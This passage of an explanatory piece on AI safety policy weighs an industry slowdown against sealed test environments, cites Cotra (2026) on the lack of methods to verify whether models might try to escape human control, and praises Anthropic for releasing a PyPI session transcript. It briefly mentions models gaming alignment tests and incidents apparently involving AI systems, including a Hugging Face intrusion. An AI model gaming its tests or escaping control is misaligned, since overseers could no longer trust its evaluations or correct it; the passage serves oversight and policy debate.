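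But a slowdown is a broad remedy for fairly specific mistakes. Anthropic thinks a sealed test environment would have prevented all four of its incidents, and the company could have checked the connection without slowing the rest of the industry. A company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Rivals that agree to slow down together may breach competition law, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for a "lawful" mechanism as well as a verifiable one.

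Verification is also difficult. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no clear standard to apply. A model may also do well on a company's alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can develop better standards.

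Companies have reasons to keep some evidence private, including the risk of helping attackers or competitors, but they can often publish more than a conclusion. Anthropic released the full 1,022-page transcript of the PyPI session, which any reader can use to challenge the company's interpretation.
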